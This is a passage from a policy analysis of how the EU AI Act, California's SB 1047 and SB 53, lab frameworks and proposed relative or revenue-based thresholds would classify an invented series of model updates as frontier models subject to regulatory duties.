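The Commission treats a model's lifecycle as beginning with the large pre-training run, and it counts everything the provider later builds on that run as the same model. This avoids most arguments about whether an update is a new model. A1 to A6 therefore all count as A0, and the duties that applied to A0 continue to apply.

Those duties include assessing risk throughout the model's life. The Commission suggests combining continuous checks with more thorough ones at regular intervals and before key decisions. If the company did the thorough checks often enough, the old test results wouldn't go unrevised for six updates. But the guidelines set no interval and don't specify whether releasing an update is a key decision.

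Treating updates as one model can also delay compliance. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the Commission applies this grace period to a model's entire life. If A0 had gone on sale in July 2025, the company could release all six updates under the grace period, as long as it never started a new pre-training run.

GPT-4.1 is probably in this position, if Epoch AI's tentative estimate that it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is right. If the rules had applied when OpenAI launched it, OpenAI would have had to notify the Commission and make its comparison with o3 in that notification.

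The rules on distillation are less clear. When a provider adds up a model's compute, it must include the compute used to generate private training data, even for answers it discarded, but not the compute that trained the larger model it distilled from. A small model distilled from A6 with 10^24 FLOP could therefore be under the threshold on its own compute. But the Commission says it interprets "model" broadly because techniques such as distillation make it hard to tell where one model ends. Under that interpretation, A6's duties might also apply to the small model.

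### Updates by someone else

Another firm that modifies the model becomes a provider in its own right only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough guide, the Commission considers whether the change used more than a third of the original model's training compute. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, stresses that this test never applies to the original provider.

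Suppose another firm had made the invented updates. Each uses 1 × 10^25 FLOP, an eighth of A0's compute, so no single update exceeds the one-third threshold, but the first three together use three eighths, which does exceed it. The guidelines refer to the compute used for "the modification" and don't specify whether successive modifications count together.

| How the firm measures its updates | First update over the line |
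|---|---|
| Each update separately, as a share of A0 | None (always 1/8) |
| Each update separately, as a share of the version before it | None (falls from 1/8 to 1/13) |
| All updates so far, as a share of A0 | A3 (3/8) |

The argument for adding up the updates is that the Commission cares about significant change, and splitting the work into stages doesn't make the change smaller. The Commission also calls the one-third figure only an indication, so it could decide that A6 was significantly different from A0 whether or not the updates reached that figure. But if three firms each made one update and passed the model on, each firm's total would still be below the threshold.

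The test also has an odd exception. If a firm can't find out or estimate how much compute the original model took, and that model has systemic risk, the firm must instead use a threshold of a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. The first update, A1, exceeds this. A firm that didn't know A0's compute would therefore become a provider at A1, while a firm that knew it could argue that none of its updates counted. Developers often keep these figures secret, so this exception may matter more than the general test.

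The European Commission's *General FAQ* calls it exceptional for a modifier to become a provider and presents the high threshold as a way to protect innovation. That is reasonable for the thousands of firms that adapt models to customer service or legal work. But the threshold would not cover a firm that used a tenth of a model's original compute to make it much better at hacking, and the Commission would have to rely on the broader wording about capabilities and risk.

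### The EU rules in 2026

The Commission gained the power to fine providers on 2 August 2026, but the threshold of 10^25 FLOP doesn't seem to have changed. In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and gave the criteria for systemic risk a lower priority. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported that by April the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, although experts and EU governments had urged one, and that tens of models might pass the threshold within months. The text of the Act on artificialintelligenceact.eu still had the 10^25 figure in September.

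The Commission may eventually rely less on compute. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by its Joint Research Centre, proposes measuring high-impact capabilities with a varied set of benchmarks. It uses principal components analysis to condense many related scores into a few numbers that account for most of the differences between models. These numbers would be a better guide than compute to how good a model is. But if regulators kept only one of them, they could miss a specialised model such as the hypothetical hacking version.

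### A threshold that follows the largest training run

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) examines a "frontier-connected threshold," which is a fixed fraction of the compute used in the largest training run so far. For instance, a regulator could identify the largest run at the start of each three-month period and cover every new model in that period that used at least a tenth as much compute. Because the threshold is set in advance, a rival's launch the day before a model's release can't change whether that model is covered.

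A relative test appeals to regulators because it keeps their workload steady. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 14 to 16 new models a year will fall within a factor of ten of the largest model from 2025 to 2028. The forecast is 6 to 8 a year within a factor of about three, and 20 to 24 within a factor of about thirty. Under fixed thresholds, the number of new models covered grows each year.

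To make these forecasts, they projected the world's AI compute, which grows about 4.1-fold a year in their central case, and set aside 30 to 40% of it for training models that companies release. They divided this training compute among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023. The steady count follows largely from that last step, because if the spread of sizes below the largest model stays the same, the number of models near the top will stay roughly the same.

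The 90% interval runs from 6 to 35 models a year, which is wide for an agency deciding how many people to hire. The historical check offers some reassurance, since all the actual counts for 2020 to 2023 fell inside the intervals, but the method's median for 2021 was 9 models within the tenfold band, and the actual count was 19.

For the invented series, everything depends on a company that has nothing to do with it:

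| Largest training run so far (FLOP) | Line at a tenth of it | Invented releases covered |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 | A0 to A6 |
| 1 × 10^27 | 1 × 10^26 | A2 to A6 |
| 2 × 10^27 | 2 × 10^26 | None |

This rule covers followers much better than one that covers only models matching the best. The invented company could be in second or tenth place and still be in scope. But followers fall out of scope when the leader pulls away. Suppose the largest run starts at 5 × 10^26 FLOP and grows 4.6-fold a year, as in Epoch AI's central forecast, while the company releases an update every three months. After six months the line has risen to about 1.07 × 10^26, just above A2's compute. The company would have to notify the regulator about A0 and A1 but not about any of the stronger models that followed.

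Kumar and Manning recognise that the choice between a relative and a fixed test depends on whether a model's risk comes from its absolute compute or from its compute relative to the frontier. The relative view suits a regulator looking mainly for new abilities, but not one concerned with known dangers.

The regulator would also have to know the size of the largest training run. Public estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute differ more than ninefold, so if it had been the largest run, the threshold would have been just as uncertain. Companies would have to report their figures, and a developer outside the regulator's jurisdiction might refuse.

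One fix is to use the lower of two thresholds, the moving one and a fixed one at 10^26. If the largest run were 2 × 10^27, the fixed threshold would still cover A3 to A6. However, the workload would no longer stay steady, because the number of models above 10^26 keeps growing.

### A capability frozen at a date

The version of SB 1047 that California's senate passed in May 2024 also joined two tests with "or". It covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or with enough compute that it could reasonably be expected to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. A developer could apply the second test before training, as with a compute threshold, but couldn't escape it by using better algorithms. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a training run of about 1.1 × 10^25 operations would meet the test after two years.

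Suppose a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations would have scored 106 on the invented scale, the same as A2. The clause then covers A2 to A6, and possibly A1, since "similar" performance is enough. It also covers the efficient model that matches A6 with 4.7 × 10^25 operations, which a plain 10^26 threshold would miss. The rival's progress does not affect which models the clause covers.

The clause would have been hard to apply because no 10^26 model was on the market in 2024 to serve as the reference. Developers would have had to estimate how well one would have performed. A list of benchmark scores would have been easier to use, though someone would have had to replace the benchmarks as models reached top scores or the answers leaked.

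When the California State Assembly rewrote the bill, it replaced this clause with the $100 million cost floor. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* links the amendments in general to complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, but doesn't give a specific reason for removing the capability test. The paper points out that the capability test added models because it was an alternative to the compute threshold, while the cost floor removed models because it was an extra condition.

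At Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million for 10^26 operations, A6 in the invented series would have cost about $98 million to train, so the final bill would have covered none of the seven releases. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute threshold, but changing the cost floor would have required a new law.

### Duties that follow the developer

All these rules require someone to classify each model. A law could instead impose duties on any company above a certain size, covering everything it builds. Nobody would then have to decide whether A3 is a new model or how far ahead of A2 it is. This approach suits duties that concern the whole organisation, such as guarding weights or publishing a regular risk report.

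California's SB 53 moves in this direction with its $500 million revenue test, but the test is an additional condition, so it narrows the law. The law would not cover the invented company until A3 crossed 10^26 operations, and after that the strictest rules would apply only if the company also met the revenue test.

With revenue as the only test, A1 to A6 would all be covered if the company earned $500 million, and none would be otherwise. There are good objections to relying on it alone:

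- A small firm can distil or modify a strong model for little money, and may earn almost nothing when it releases the result.
- A supermarket chain with a simple chatbot earns far more than $500 million, so the law would need some other test to leave it out.
- A developer could put its models in a subsidiary with few sales, unless the law counted the whole group.
- Revenue usually arrives after a model is on sale, which is too late for tests before release.

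A test based on AI research spending would deal with the second objection and much of the fourth, since a company pays for chips and researchers before it has anything to sell. It wouldn't solve the problem of the small firm.

Developer-level duties also don't determine which models need expensive tests. A large company may release dozens of models a year, and if the law lets it choose which to test, it could test only those more capable than its last release. The developer test works best for deciding which companies are covered, with a second rule to decide when one of their models needs a full assessment.

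### OpenAI's two documents

OpenAI has in effect combined several of these rules. Its Frontier Governance Framework covers the models that California and EU law single out. Its Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI still calls the foundation for managing the most serious risks, covers models with a plausible chance of reaching a dangerous capability.

One advantage of this arrangement is that the legal definition can cover a large model that OpenAI considers unremarkable, while OpenAI can still test a small distilled model for dangerous abilities if it falls below every legal threshold. The legal document also sets a much lower threshold for harm than the Preparedness Framework, covering risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. Many capability levels are nearly identical in the two documents, so OpenAI can use the same tests for both.

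A company with the same two documents would cover every release in the invented series under the EU presumption, starting with A0. If the Commission exempted A0, the California threshold would bring the series back in at A3. Before that, the company alone would decide whether anyone tested A1 and A2, and it can rewrite the document that guides that decision.

### Should the category stay small?

Maldonado, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants a definition of "frontier" that evolves so the category stays small. She proposes that Congress ask the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, to write the definition in consultation with industry. She contrasts the EU's power to change its thresholds with SB 53, which requires only an annual reassessment.

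Under the alternative definition, a model would qualify by meeting any one of several tests and would not lose that status when a better model appeared. SB 1047's May 2024 draft was close to this. Such a rule would keep covering a dangerous ability after it became common, when more people could misuse it.

Kumar and Manning warn that covering more models could strain regulators as well as developers. They suggest either excluding some models or making the duties lighter for less risky ones while building up the regulator's staff. The second option would still allow problems to be noticed, because even the two-hundredth model above a threshold could still get cheap tests.

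Maldonado wants the definition to track dangerous capabilities and also to cover relatively few models. Under her proposal, the line could therefore rise because models at a certain level had proved harmless, or only because the list had become too long. The EU's power is similarly ambiguous. The Commission may adjust the thresholds so that they "continue to reflect the state of the art", which could mean lowering them as training becomes more efficient or raising them as the best models improve.

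The table applies the rules to the invented updates, assuming exact measurement and, for the rules with time limits, one update a month. It leaves out A0, which the company fully assessed.

| Rule | Updates covered | What could change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Matches or exceeds the industry's best | None | The rival falling behind |
| Beats every model in wide use for a year | None at one release a year, A2 to A6 at two | The pace of releases |
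| Beats the company's previous release by 5 points | None | A larger single step |
| Beats the company's previous release at all | A1 to A6 | Measurement error |
| Beats the company's best, released or not | None, with an internal model at 120 | A release above 120 |
| Beats the last fully assessed model by more than 5 points | A2, A4, A6 | The company changing the margin |
| Anthropic, 2024 to 2026 (4 times effective compute, or six months) | A6 | Faster gains in efficiency |
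| OpenAI, 2023 (more than 2 times effective compute) | None without gains in efficiency | A gain of more than 1.14 times by A6 |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 (6 times, or three months) | A3, A6 | Faster gains in efficiency |
| OpenAI, 2025 (plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold) | Depends on OpenAI's judgement | Test results |
| Anthropic since 2026, separate analysis | None, with a short analysis of each update | Leaving some updates unanalysed |
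| More than 10^26 FLOP, updates counted | A3 to A6 | A fresh run with better methods |
| More than 10^26 FLOP, original run only | None | A larger original run |
| Scores above 110 | A4 to A6 | Poor tests, or no tests |
| EU presumption above 10^25 FLOP | A1 to A6 | A successful rebuttal |
| EU one-third test, if another firm makes the updates | None separately, A3 to A6 added up | The firm not knowing A0's compute (A1 to A6) |
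| Within tenfold of a largest run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP | A1 to A6 | The leader pulling away |
| Within tenfold of a largest run of 2 × 10^27 FLOP | None | A wider band |
| SB 1047, May 2024 (as good as a 10^26 model of 2024) | A2 to A6 | The estimate of what that model would have scored |
| SB 1047, final | None | A higher price for compute |
| Developer earns at least $500 million | A1 to A6 if it does, none if not | Corporate structure |
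| SB 53 | A3 to A6 | Revenue, for the strictest rules |
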